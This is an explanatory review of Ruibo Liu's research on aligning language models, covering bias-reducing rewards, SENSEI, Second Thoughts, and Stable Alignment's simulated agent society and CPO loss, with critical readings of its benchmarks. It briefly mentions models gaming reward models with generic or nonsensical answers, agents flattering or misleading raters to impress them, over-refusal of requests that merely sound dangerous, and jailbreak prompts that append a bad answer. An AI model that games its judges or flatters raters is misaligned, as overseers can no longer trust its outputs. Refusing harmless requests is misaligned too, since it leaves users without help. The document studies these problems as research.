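# Ruibo Liu's work on aligning language models through simulated interaction and synthetic data

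## Ruibo Liu's career and his first methods for teaching models values

Ruibo Liu is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on language models, programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. His best-known claim is that these models can learn social values largely from feedback that other models generate, with far less human labelling than usual methods need. He and his co-authors put this claim into practice in Stable Alignment, a 2024 method that trains a model on recorded exchanges among 100 simulated agents. They call their goal social alignment, which means making a model behave according to established social values.

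The usual methods start from a model that has already trained on a large part of the web. Such a model can continue almost any text plausibly, and plausible text includes insults, falsehoods and bad advice. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest correction. People supply good answers, and further training pushes the model to reproduce them. SFT gives the model something to imitate but no measure of how bad a bad answer is, and a reward model fills that gap: developers collect human ratings or comparisons of answers and train a second model to predict them, so that a program can stand in for the human judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well on the reward model, usually by maximising

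$$E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the new model $\pi$ has drifted from the old one $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Nearly all of Liu's work as a student uses some version of this penalty. Liu later used OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF in 2022, as a point of comparison.

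Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper alternative is synthetic data, which is training or test data generated by algorithms, models or simulations rather than directly by people.

Liu earned his PhD in computer science at Dartmouth College in June 2024 under Soroush Vosoughi, who co-wrote all his early alignment papers. In his thesis, *Aligning Language Models with the Human World* (Liu, 2024), he traced the bad behaviour of language models to the web text they train on and proposed having them learn from "grounded experiences or simulated social interactions". The work on grounded experiences includes Mind's Eye, which feeds the output of a physics simulator to a language model. Liu also discussed scalable oversight, the use of AI assistance to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check unaided.

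According to his own web page, Liu is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and helped develop Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma. The page is undated, and the newest models it lists are from 2024, so it may be out of date. It also lists a best paper award from AAAI 2021, a large AI conference that gave three such awards from 9,034 submissions. Google Research's *Ruibo Liu* page describes him with the phrase "Moonshot AI research," which refers to the kind of work he does at Google and is not evidence that he joined the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

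### Steering GPT-2 with automatic rewards

Liu's first project with generated text had little to do with values. *Data Boost* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to write training examples for text classifiers in areas where labelled examples are scarce. To steer GPT-2 towards a class, such as ironic tweets, the method builds a lexicon of the 500 or 1,000 words that score highest for that class. The score of a word $x$ for a class $c$ is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of all uses of $x$ that fall in class $c$, and the share of all words in class $c$ that are $x$.

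Before GPT-2 picks each token, Data Boost computes a reward for closeness to the lexicon and subtracts a KL penalty for diverging from ordinary GPT-2. It then adjusts the model's hidden states (its internal record of the text so far) to raise the total, without changing the network's weights. When only a tenth of the training data was available, the extra examples raised F1, a standard accuracy score for classifiers, by 8.7 percent on average across three tweet-classification tasks.

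Adding generated text to real text helped, but F1 fell by 0.060 to 0.068 when Liu and colleagues kept the training set the same size and replaced three-quarters of the original tweets with generated ones. The gains from adding text were also smaller, about one point, for sarcasm, metaphor and formality, which have few telltale words that a lexicon could list.

A year later the team applied the same reward design to political slant in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia et al., 2021). They gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences containing a first name, a US state or a political topic. A classifier trained on news articles from ten American outlets then scored each continuation from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). *Indirect bias* is the distance between the distribution of scores for one option, such as Republican states, and the distribution for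 all the options together. It would be zero if the state in the prompt made no difference. *Direct bias* is the absolute difference between the indirect bias under prompts that declare a liberal side, such as one beginning "I am a democrat", and the indirect bias under prompts that declare a conservative one. Neither measure shows which way the model leans, a limitation the team acknowledges for indirect bias.

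They tried two rewards to reduce the bias. One uses lists of 250 liberal and 250 conservative words and is higher for tokens that are far from both lists and equally far from each. The other uses a second classifier and gives each token a reward of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the side the classifier rates more likely. This reward peaks at $\log 2$, about 0.69, when both sides are equally likely ($p = 1/2$), and falls to zero when $p = 1$.

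The classifier reward cut indirect bias, averaged over names, states and topics, from 1.313 to 0.339. People noticed a much smaller change, with 170 raters putting ordinary GPT-2 at 4.72 and the steered versions at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of perceived bias. I would tentatively put more weight on the raters, but bias fell on both measures.

The steering classifier and the judging classifier were both trained on the same collection of news articles, so part of the larger drop may come from quirks they share.

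In 2022, the team published a follow-up paper, *Quantifying and alleviating political bias in language models*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The problem persisted after GPT-2. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Newer remedies still intervene in much the same place. For example, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) derives a "bias direction" from contrasting pairs of political statements and shifts the model's internal activations during generation, across several languages.

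### SENSEI: spreading one score over a whole text

A reward for correcting political slant can aim for the middle, but moral judgement has no such midpoint, and an immoral sentence may be perfectly good English. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* with a short story. Miles needs help getting to the airport in a wheelchair and calls his friend Amy. A GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on such stories gave a loss of 0.023 to the ending in which Amy helps and 0.019 to the one in which she stays home to watch television. Lower loss means likelier text, so the model rated the ending in which she stays home as more likely.

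Their diagnosis depends on the asymmetry of KL divergence. Ordinary training minimises $D_{KL}(p_{World}\|p_{LM})$, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that occurs in its data. The model therefore assigns probability to everything people write, kind or cruel. A test of values concerns the reverse divergence, $D_{KL}(p_{LM}\|p_{Human})$, which penalises a model for producing anything that people would not endorse. Nobody can compute this directly because $p_{Human}$ has no known formula.

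SENSEI, the method in the paper, uses a reward instead. A classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable responses takes the context and the finished response and returns one score. This is a weak signal. If a forty-token response scores badly, the score does not show whether the problem began at the third token or the thirtieth, yet training has to adjust the model's choice at all forty.

So SENSEI adds a *critic*, a small extra layer on top of GPT-2 that outputs an estimate $V(s_t)$ of the reward at every step $t$, given the tokens so far. Training pulls the estimate towards the final score $r$ less a drift penalty:

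$$L_{Critic}=\mathrm{MSE}\left[\,r-D_{KL}(\pi^{ref}_t\|\pi_t)-V(s_t)\right]$$

In the story about Miles, a good critic's estimate should sink as soon as the text has Amy refusing, well before the sentence ends. The *actor* is the part that chooses tokens. For each token it receives a value $Q_t$, which adds up the critic's estimates for the steps that follow and counts each later step a little less (by a factor of 0.95). The actor then minimises

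$$L_{Actor}=-\frac{\pi_t(a_t|s_t)}{\pi^{ref}_t(a_t|s_t)}\,Q_t+\alpha\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)$$

The first term makes a token $a_t$ more probable when the critic predicts good results after it. The second makes the model less likely to settle too early on a few safe choices.

Liu and colleagues compared SENSEI with five other methods, all using GPT-2 medium. Besides plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning on acceptable examples only ("data filtering"), these were PPLM and context distillation, which restrict the model's choice of words, and DialoGPT, which generates several candidates and re-ranks them. The datasets were Moral Stories (short social situations with moral and immoral actions), the deontology part of ETHICS (everyday duties and excuses) and RealToxicityPrompts. For four of the six methods the paper reports both a classifier's verdict and the ratings of human readers, 210 in all:

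| Method | Moral Stories: accuracy / human rating | ETHICS: accuracy / human rating | RealToxicityPrompts: accuracy / human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8% / 4.77 | 69.8% / 4.57 | 70.3% / 5.23 |
| Data filtering | 60.4% / 5.22 | 70.4% / 4.85 | 79.2% / 5.25 |
| DialoGPT | 75.3% / 4.81 | 85.3% / 4.73 | 82.2% / 5.45 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% / 5.25 | 93.1% / 4.91 | 90.3% / 5.61 |

"Accuracy" is the share of responses that a classifier counts as aligned, and the human ratings run from 1 to 7. SENSEI scores highest in every column, but on Moral Stories it leads data filtering by 33 points on accuracy and only 0.03 in human ratings. The same classifier supplied SENSEI's reward during training, which is a reason to distrust the larger gap. The human ratings still favour SENSEI over plain fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin on all three datasets. The critic also seems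 to help, since accuracy on ETHICS fell from 93.1 to 79.8 percent without it, though that figure comes from the same classifier.

### Second Thoughts: learning from edits

SENSEI teaches a model to write a good response from scratch. In practice, a model's input may already contain something objectionable, written by a user or by the model itself, and models tend to continue in the same vein. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to repair such text. Each training example has a context, an unaligned response (the source) and an aligned one (the target). The method inserts a *chain of edits* between the two responses, listing the steps that turn the source into the target.

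Nobody writes these chains by hand. An algorithm finds the cheapest sequence of insertions, deletions and replacements, the classic "edit distance" problem. If $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ tokens of the source into the first $j$ tokens of the target, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+c_{del},\;D(i,j-1)+c_{ins},\;D(i-1,j-1)+c_{rep}\}$$

where the replacement is free if the two tokens already match. The algorithm fills in the table of costs from the shortest fragments upwards and then traces the cheapest route back.

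In one of the paper's examples, someone must put out a fire with an object within five feet. The source is "I choose to extinguish it with my hand", and the repaired version is "I will run and call for help". If each word is a token and "I" stays, seven source words must become six target words, with none in common. When every operation has a weight of 1, the lowest possible total is 7, from one deletion and six replacements. The paper's chain deletes "choose" and replaces the other six words. If a replacement has a weight of 2, this chain totals 13, but so does deleting all seven words and inserting six new ones, so the algorithm may return a different chain for the same pair. Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm with five weight settings on each pair to get more training data from it.

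A small program turns each chain into plain English, and GPT-2 trains on the whole sequence: context, source, edits, target. At test time it receives only the context and the source, and writes the edits and the new response itself. (It wrote the fire example that way.)

After this stage the model's responses were often decent but irrelevant. In one example, a boy calls his friends pigs over lunch, and the model has him tell them that his favourite ice cream is chocolate. The authors added a round of reinforcement learning aimed mainly at coherence. They made negative examples by pairing each context with a target from a different context, and tried two ways of using them. In *adversarial imitation*, a second model trains only on the mismatched examples, and the main model is rewarded for choosing tokens to which the second model assigns low probability. In *value modelling*, a classifier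 learns to tell matched from mismatched examples and its score becomes the reward, with a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied.

This time, 297 human readers rated how far each edit improved the original response. With value modelling, Second Thoughts averaged 4.85 out of 7 on Moral Stories, 5.48 on MIC (a set of chatbot answers marked against moral rules of thumb) and 5.57 on ETHICS. InstructGPT, with about four times as many parameters, scored 4.20, 3.92 and 3.06. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because Second Thoughts had trained on these datasets, while InstructGPT worked from a one-line instruction that the authors had deliberately tuned only lightly. Without reinforcement learning, Second Thoughts scored 3.80 on Moral Stories, below InstructGPT.

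The authors also tested whether the method transfers to values absent from training, which is a fairer test of generality. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on two small collections, TruthfulQA and HHH ("helpful, honest and harmless"). When trained on Moral Stories or MIC, the model overtook InstructGPT on TruthfulQA after about a quarter of one pass through the data. Removing the edit chains hurt performance substantially, especially early in training. Training on ETHICS did little to improve performance on HHH.

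A person can also change the edits in a chain. Readers had rated the fire answer only 2.51 for coherence, since running for help doesn't answer the question. An annotator changed the replacement text to "will take something like sand", the model added "to avoid injuring myself", and the coherence rating rose to 4.78.

Ratings also varied with readers' politics. Readers placed themselves on a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, and each step towards the Republican end was associated with a rating 0.16 points lower for the value-modelling version, a difference of nearly a full point across the scale. The authors suggest that conservative readers may be more sceptical of such systems, or liberal readers more familiar with them. An average rating of "alignment with human values" therefore depends partly on who the raters are.

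Both methods still needed a good deal of human-labelled data. Liu and colleagues write that Second Thoughts requires no extra human labelling, meaning none beyond the existing datasets it uses, which are Moral Stories (20,000 examples), MIC (38,000) and ETHICS (25,356). SENSEI also used Moral Stories and ETHICS, and only its 10,000 toxicity examples were labelled by an automatic scorer. Second Thoughts has the stricter data requirement, because every edit chain needs both a bad and a good response to the same situation. Liu and colleagues also expected to need new human demonstrations whenever values changed. Stable Alignment later took its drafts, ratings and revisions from simulated agents.

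## How Stable Alignment simulates a society and trains a model on it

People learn norms from one another. They say something, see how others take it and adjust, partly to make a better impression. Liu was the lead author of *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presented Stable Alignment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The paper contrasts people with language models, which it says train "in social isolation" and learn to recite stock refusals. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since RLHF does give a model feedback on how well an answer was received, though only as a single number. In the simulated society, an answer also gets written criticism and a second draft, and the model trains on all of these.

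The paper criticises RLHF for two main reasons. First, a reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained against it can find answers that the reward model overrates. In the preprint of the same name, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) mention generic replies and long, nonsensical ones that score well while dodging a controversial question. Second, the reward model has to stay in memory beside the language model throughout training, and an accurate one may be large.

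### The SANDBOX society

The simulated society, SANDBOX, is a ten-by-ten grid with one agent in each cell. Each agent is a large language model with a memory attached. Liu and colleagues built three of these societies, one each on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The two text-davinci models have 175 billion parameters each, and the size of GPT-4 is not public. The team took 9,662 questions for the agents to discuss from the dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for its RLHF research.

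Each agent's memory has two parts. An internal cache stores the agent's past questions and answers. When a new question arrives, the program compares it with the stored questions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If the closest match is similar enough, the program adds the old answer to the agent's prompt, and the new answer has to be consistent with it. An external dictionary stores other agents' feedback on each draft and revision.

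The agents also follow a rule, stated in the preprint, that they should improve the impression they leave by "better aligning your responses with social values". This gives them an incentive to write answers that others will rate more highly. OpenAI's models stay fixed during the simulation, so an agent can improve between rounds only through what its memory adds to the prompt.

Separate observer agents rate every answer before and after revision, from 1 to 7, on two scales. *Alignment* is how well the answer fits shared social values, and *engagement* is how much the observer would like to keep talking to the agent. The observers run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and have no memory, so earlier rounds cannot affect their ratings.

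The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. Liu and colleagues call this point Pareto optimality, which strictly means that neither rating could rise without the other falling. A plateau in the product doesn't show this, because the agents may have stopped producing better responses even though better ones are possible. The product also favours balanced ratings, since averages of 5 and 5 give 25 while 6 and 4 give 24. The example run on the project's GitHub page, agi-templar's *Stable Alignment*, used 100 text-davinci-003 agents and 50 rounds.

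The simulation is a society only in a limited sense. The prompt that collects agents' alignment ratings already defines a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, although Liu and colleagues write of encouraging social norms to emerge. The agents can usefully work out what these words mean for a particular question, but they have little room to arrive at different values. They are also very alike, because the drafting prompt identifies each agent only by a number from 1 to 100. Two agents in the same society therefore differ in little besides their memories and the randomness of text generation. Liu and colleagues say that each stored answer reflects a group's consensus, but the group consists of copies of one model.

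Rewarding a good impression could also go wrong, because people sometimes impress others by flattering or misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) note a growing body of work that finds promise in optimising models with simulated users, but their own paper is about misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. SANDBOX has some protection against this risk because its observers score alignment separately from engagement.

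### One question through Back-Scatter

Back-Scatter is the procedure for a single exchange. One of the paper's example questions is how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. The paper doesn't show every step for this question, so the answers and ratings below are invented.

The program picks a central agent and finds the agents it could talk to, either nearby on the grid or further away. It leaves some out at random, since people don't consult everyone they could. The central agent checks its memory for a similar question and writes a draft. Suppose the draft explains when the register is least closely watched.

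The active agents receive the question and the draft. Each returns a rating and a reason, for example a 2 because the answer would help someone rob an employer. The program adds these comments to the central agent's prompt, along with its memory and draft, and the agent writes a revision meant to be better received. The revision might decline to help, mention the legal risk and suggest where someone short of money could get help. The observers rate both versions, for example 2 for the draft and 6 for the revision, and the revision enters the agent's memory, where it will constrain answers to similar questions.

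The exchange ends without a follow-up from the person who asked. Liu and colleagues say this should be improved, because a model trained on single questions may refuse a request that only sounds dangerous before finding out what the person wants. According to the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), Wang and colleagues later extended the approach to multi-turn conversations in which characters with different social roles pursue goals.

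### Turning the records into training data

One exchange produces a bad answer, criticism of it, a better answer and ratings for both. Liu and colleagues turn these into three kinds of training example, each used in its own stage of training.

| Stage | What the model receives | What it learns to write | Loss | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | The best-rated of several answers | CPO | 48,800 |
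| Self-critic | A question and an answer, good or bad | Feedback on the answer | SFT | 94,600 |
| Realignment | A question and a bad answer | Feedback, then a better answer | CPO | 25,600 |

Imitation trains the model to answer well, and self-critic trains it to explain why an answer is good or bad. The model needs the second skill for realignment, where it has to criticise a bad answer and then replace it.

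Realignment is close to Second Thoughts, Liu's earlier method for repairing text, except that the agents write the repairs, so no algorithm has to work out a chain of edits. It is meant to help the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its training. Such prompts often contain bad behaviour for the model to continue, and a realignment example shows it how to respond well in that situation. The preprint describes an easier version of the task, in which the input includes the peers' feedback and the model writes only the revision.

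Liu and colleagues give conflicting totals for the data. The main text reports 169,000 samples, but the appendix lists about 42,000 for version 1.0 and 93,800 for version 2.0. The breakdown that agi-templar published on GitHub resolves most of the conflict. It lists 93,800 samples for the full version 1 set, whose sources include ChatGPT agents, and 169,000 for the full version 2 set, in which GPT-4 replaces ChatGPT. The sample counts in the table above are for version 2.

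The files on GitHub are smaller selections, with imitation, self-critic and realignment samples in a 5:1:1 ratio. At that ratio, a file with all 29,800 imitation samples from version 1 would hold about 41,700 samples in total, so the figure of 42,000 is probably the size of the version 1 download.

In version 2, text-davinci-002 supplied 18,200 of the 25,600 realignment samples and GPT-4 only 4,000, although GPT-4 supplied more imitation samples. In version 1, ChatGPT supplied just 700 of the 7,000 realignment samples. This is probably because better models write fewer bad drafts to repair. If so, stronger agents would produce less of the realignment data that the method relies on to resist jailbreaks.

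The model trained on this data is Alpaca, which is much smaller than the agents. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instruction-following examples generated by GPT-3. Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA out of the simulation to avoid model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-generated text.

In Stable Alignment, social training comes last, after general training on web text and on instructions. Further training could weaken its effects, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment to test this. An open-weight language model would train in two environments, one that rewards conduct based on human evaluations and one that rewards finishing the task regardless of conduct. Training in both orders would show how quickly task training undoes the effects of social training, and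 how much human feedback it takes to undo bad habits learned from the tasks.

### The CPO loss

Imitation and realignment both use Contrastive Preference Optimization, or CPO. (A later method for machine translation has the same name.) Training proceeds in small batches of answers to the same question, usually one good answer and three worse ones. For each batch the model minimises

$$J_{CPO}=J_{best}+\lambda\sum_{i\neq best}\max\{J_{best}-J_i+(r_{best}-r_i)\cdot M,\;0\}$$

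Here $r_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, and $r_{best}$ is the highest rating in the batch. $J_i$ is the ordinary SFT loss on answer $i$, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability, and $J_{best}$ is the same loss on the best-rated answer. $M$ is a constant that converts a gap in ratings into a gap in loss, called the margin. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and Liu and colleagues recommend 0.2.

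The first term alone would be SFT on the best answer. The sum adds a penalty for every worse answer whose likelihood under the model isn't yet far enough below that of the best one. The required gap is larger for lower-rated answers, so an answer rated 1 must end up further behind than an answer rated 5.

Take four invented answers with ratings 7, 5, 2 and 1 and losses 2.0, 2.1, 2.8 and 1.9. Let $M$ be 0.1 and $\lambda$ be 0.2. The best answer has a loss of 2.0, and the other three compare with it as follows:

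| Rating | Loss | $J_{best}-J_i$ | Margin | Total | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The answer rated 1 is the main problem, because the model assigns it a higher likelihood than the best answer. The answer rated 2 is already far enough below the best answer that it adds no penalty. The penalties add up to 0.8, so the loss is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.16.

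The paper's pseudocode gives a different result. It averages the three totals before clipping, which replaces a negative number with zero. The average of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7 is about 0.167, which gives a loss of about 2.03. Part of the difference comes from dividing by three. The preprint's equation clips before averaging, which would give 2.05 for the same batch.

The order of the two steps also changes what the model learns. The answer rated 2 adds nothing to the penalty in the equation, but its −0.3 stays in the average in the pseudocode. With the pseudocode, training therefore keeps making that answer less likely, and the −0.3 cancels part of the penalty for the answer rated 1.

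The pseudocode also has an indexing error. It looks up each rating in a sorted list by the answer's position in the unsorted batch, which is reliable only if the batch runs from worst to best. If the invented batch ran from best to worst, the answer rated 1 would get a margin of zero and the loss would be 2.00, with no penalty. The preprint describes batches that show progressive improvement, so the real data may well have run from worst to best.

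These details may have mattered less in practice, because the actual margins seem to have been much larger. The training command on GitHub sets $M$ to 10, so a gap of two points in the raw ratings would give a margin of 20. The command also passes the rating scale as a setting, so the code may divide by 7 first, but even then the margin would be about 2.9. With margins that large, few totals would fall below zero, and clipping early or late would usually give the same result.

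Liu and colleagues write that the margin makes the model work harder to unlearn low-rated answers. The model does have to move further from these answers, but the equation achieves this by pushing for more steps. Every answer that still incurs a penalty gets the same push per step, whether its rating is 1 or 5. As the penalties fall to zero, only SFT on the best answers remains.

### What "more scalable" means

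The claim that Stable Alignment is more scalable than RLHF is about computing. In RLHF, the language model repeatedly writes an answer, gets a score from the reward model and updates, and each step can't start until the previous one finishes. This requires at least two models in memory. Stable Alignment collects all its answers and ratings before training, so only the model being trained has to be in memory. The simulations can run in parallel, limited mainly by how many requests OpenAI's servers accept. Training took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting the simulation.

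Stable Alignment does save memory, but so do other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Liu and colleagues compare it with, also trains on recorded preferences without a separate reward model.

Recording everything before training also helps with reward gaming, because the ratings are already fixed and the model can't search for new answers that fool the judge. The observers' mistakes still affect training, since their ratings determine which answer in a batch counts as best. Some of this searching may also have happened already inside SANDBOX, where agents revise their answers to please raters.

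Scalability in this sense also depends on having better models to learn from. Liu and colleagues describe their approach as training smaller models with "proper AI supervision from larger LMs". The text-davinci agents have 25 times as many parameters as the model trained on their interactions. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and the observer model with RLHF, so it had already done much of the human labelling and reward modelling that Stable Alignment avoids. The version the team released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used human judgements more directly. Before applying Stable Alignment, the team trained it with SFT on the answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's dataset.

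A larger teacher isn't strictly necessary. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), a single model plays all the social roles and then trains on the results. But when the researchers compared three models as the simulator on 100 questions, GPT-4 judged the answers better as the simulator got larger.

Relying on commercial models also makes the simulation hard to repeat. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, a few months before the ICLR conference. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* then set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a version of the observer model, and gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4. Researchers can still train new models on the recorded exchanges, but anyone who reruns the simulation will have to use different agents.

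## What the Stable Alignment experiments show

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested their model, Alpaca trained with Stable Alignment, against seven others on six benchmarks. It beat all seven on every benchmark and came close to that year's ChatGPT on two.

People rate the models' answers on HH and HH-A from 1 to 10. HH has 200 questions that test whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. They come from the same Anthropic dataset as the questions in SANDBOX, the simulated society, but the team made sure no question was in both sets. HH-A, the adversarial version, adds a bad answer to the end of each prompt.

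In the other four benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers. Three of them (Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS) use datasets that other researchers made and Liu's team had already used for Second Thoughts. In these three, the model has to prefer the acceptable response. The fourth, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common falsehoods.

Two of the baselines were plain LLaMA and Alpaca. The other five were trained on the SANDBOX data, each with a different method. SFT trains the model to copy the good answers, TRLX is an open-source version of RLHF, and Chain-of-Hindsight trains on answers together with verbal judgements of them. DPO makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. RRHF trains the model to rank several answers by likelihood in the same order as their ratings.

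| Model | HH | HH-A | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 40% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| Alpaca + SFT | 6.31 | 3.49 | 47% | 54% | 51% | 34% |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 | 52% | 57% | 53% | 31% |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 | 5.72 | 54% | 54% | 56% | 29% |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 63% | 61% | 57% | 36% |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 74% | 67% | 63% | 38% |
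| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 70% | 66% | 62% | 40% |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 72% | 68% | 64% | 47% |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 78% | 73% | 65% | 53% |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 | 84% | 79% | 76% | 60% |

The paper gives a spread beside each score, about 1.6 for the HH ratings, but doesn't define it. If that is the standard deviation across the 200 answers, Stable Alignment's lead of 0.81 over DPO is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Its two-point lead over RRHF on ETHICS is much less certain.

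### Where the gains come from

With the imitation stage alone, Stable Alignment performs about as well as RRHF. It leads by 0.03 on both HH and HH-A but trails on Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS. So the CPO loss doesn't seem to explain the final model's lead.

Most of the lead comes from realignment, in which the model learns to repair a bad answer. Without this stage, HH-A falls from 8.23 to 6.59 and HH falls to 6.56, about level with DPO. Self-critic training uses more than half of the samples but adds much less, except on TruthfulQA, where it raises accuracy from 40 to 47 percent.

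This complicates the comparison with the rival methods, even though they had access to the same data. DPO and RRHF learn from comparisons and rankings, so they don't use the agents' written feedback. The paper also doesn't report whether they were trained on realignment prompts. Training DPO on prompts that already contain a bad answer would show how much of Stable Alignment's lead comes from the prompts and how much from the method.

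The same doubt applies to the claim about jailbreaks. An HH-A prompt is a question followed by a bad answer, and the model had trained on thousands of realignment examples in nearly the same form. Its score shows that it learned to handle this form of attack, but HH-A contains no jailbreaks that use role-play, disguised wording or a long build-up. Liu and colleagues also print a few other examples, including a request to take money from a bank to help the poor, which the model refused.

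HH-A doesn't seem very hard for good models. It uses the same questions as HH with a bad answer added, yet Stable Alignment scored 0.88 higher on it than on HH, and ChatGPT scored 0.71 higher. Perhaps the bad answer makes the danger obvious, so the model refuses and raters give the refusal high marks.

### One agent or a hundred

These results don't show whether simulating a society was worthwhile. The closest test is in the paper's appendix, where Liu and colleagues generated the training data with a single agent. The resulting model scored 7.22 on HH, compared with 7.35 for the model trained on the full society's data and 5.49 for Alpaca, so using one agent gave about 93 percent of the improvement over Alpaca.

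The society made a bigger difference on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. On a scale where higher is better, Alpaca scored 10.6, the model with one teacher 11.5 and the model with the full society 13.7. The newer LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern on both tests.

The single agent was at a disadvantage, though, because it couldn't improve its answers during the simulation. A fairer comparison would be with one strong model that criticises and revises its own drafts, using as much computing as the society. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show that a society would outperform such a model.

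*Sparta Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to expect several models to do better than one. It argues that a single model tends to write similar answers with similar faults, and that its biased judgements of its own work reinforce those faults. But this argument supports mixing different models, and each SANDBOX society runs on copies of one model. Each society may therefore have much the same problem, although the final dataset combines several societies.

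Stable Alignment helped weak models far more than strong ones. Of two Google models, PaLM 2-M rose from 6.21 to 7.49 on HH, while the larger PaLM 2-L rose only from 7.33 to 7.55. With data from the full society, every model ended up between 7.30 and 7.55, whatever its starting score. This would happen if the models caught up with their teachers and then had little left to learn from them, but a ceiling in the human ratings could produce the same pattern.

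The simulated agents don't seem to need RLHF. Liu and colleagues repeated the simulation using only agents without reward-model training, such as text-davinci-002, and the scores hardly changed (7.31 on HH and 8.22 on HH-A). This weakens the objection that Stable Alignment merely passes on human preferences that OpenAI had already collected, but doesn't remove it if the observers still ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, as they did in the main experiments.

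### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers, collecting 1,000 judgements for each pair of methods. Stable Alignment won more than half of its comparisons with every rival except ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated it at least as good as ChatGPT in 66 percent of comparisons on HH and 69 percent on HH-A, but these figures include ties, so they don't show that crowdworkers usually preferred it.

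The printed instructions for these comparisons also use the label "A" both for answer A being better and for a tie. This is probably just a mistake in the paper, but if the crowdworkers saw the same labels, some ties may have counted as wins.

In a separate study, 206 people in the United States rated four models on a seven-point scale for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, impartiality and engagement. The average harmlessness scores were 5.52 for Stable Alignment, 5.69 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for Alpaca with SFT. Stable Alignment was rated significantly more engaging than ChatGPT (4.68 against 4.15), and the two didn't differ significantly on the other four measures.

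The SANDBOX observers had also rated engagement, so the simulation may well have helped here. Liu and colleagues also point out that their model rarely opens with "As an AI language model", but all four of its sample answers in the paper begin "I'm sorry, but", which is close to the stock refusals that the method was meant to replace. The answers do go on to say more than that. When someone asks how to remove fingerprints from a gun, the model refuses, mentions the legal consequences and gives advice on safe storage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are generic and suggest that LLaMA's small size may be part of the reason.

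They also acknowledge that the agents exchange only text, that the experiments are mainly in English, and that the simulation treats social norms as fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) warned that the data may inherit the biases of the models behind the agents. In the ICLR version, they add that public models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that representing some groups may require models trained on data from those communities.

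### Whether simulated agents behave like people

Simulated conversations can look more successful than they should. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared two ways of producing them. In "script" mode, one model has access to every character's goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, a separate model plays each character and is given only what that character would know.

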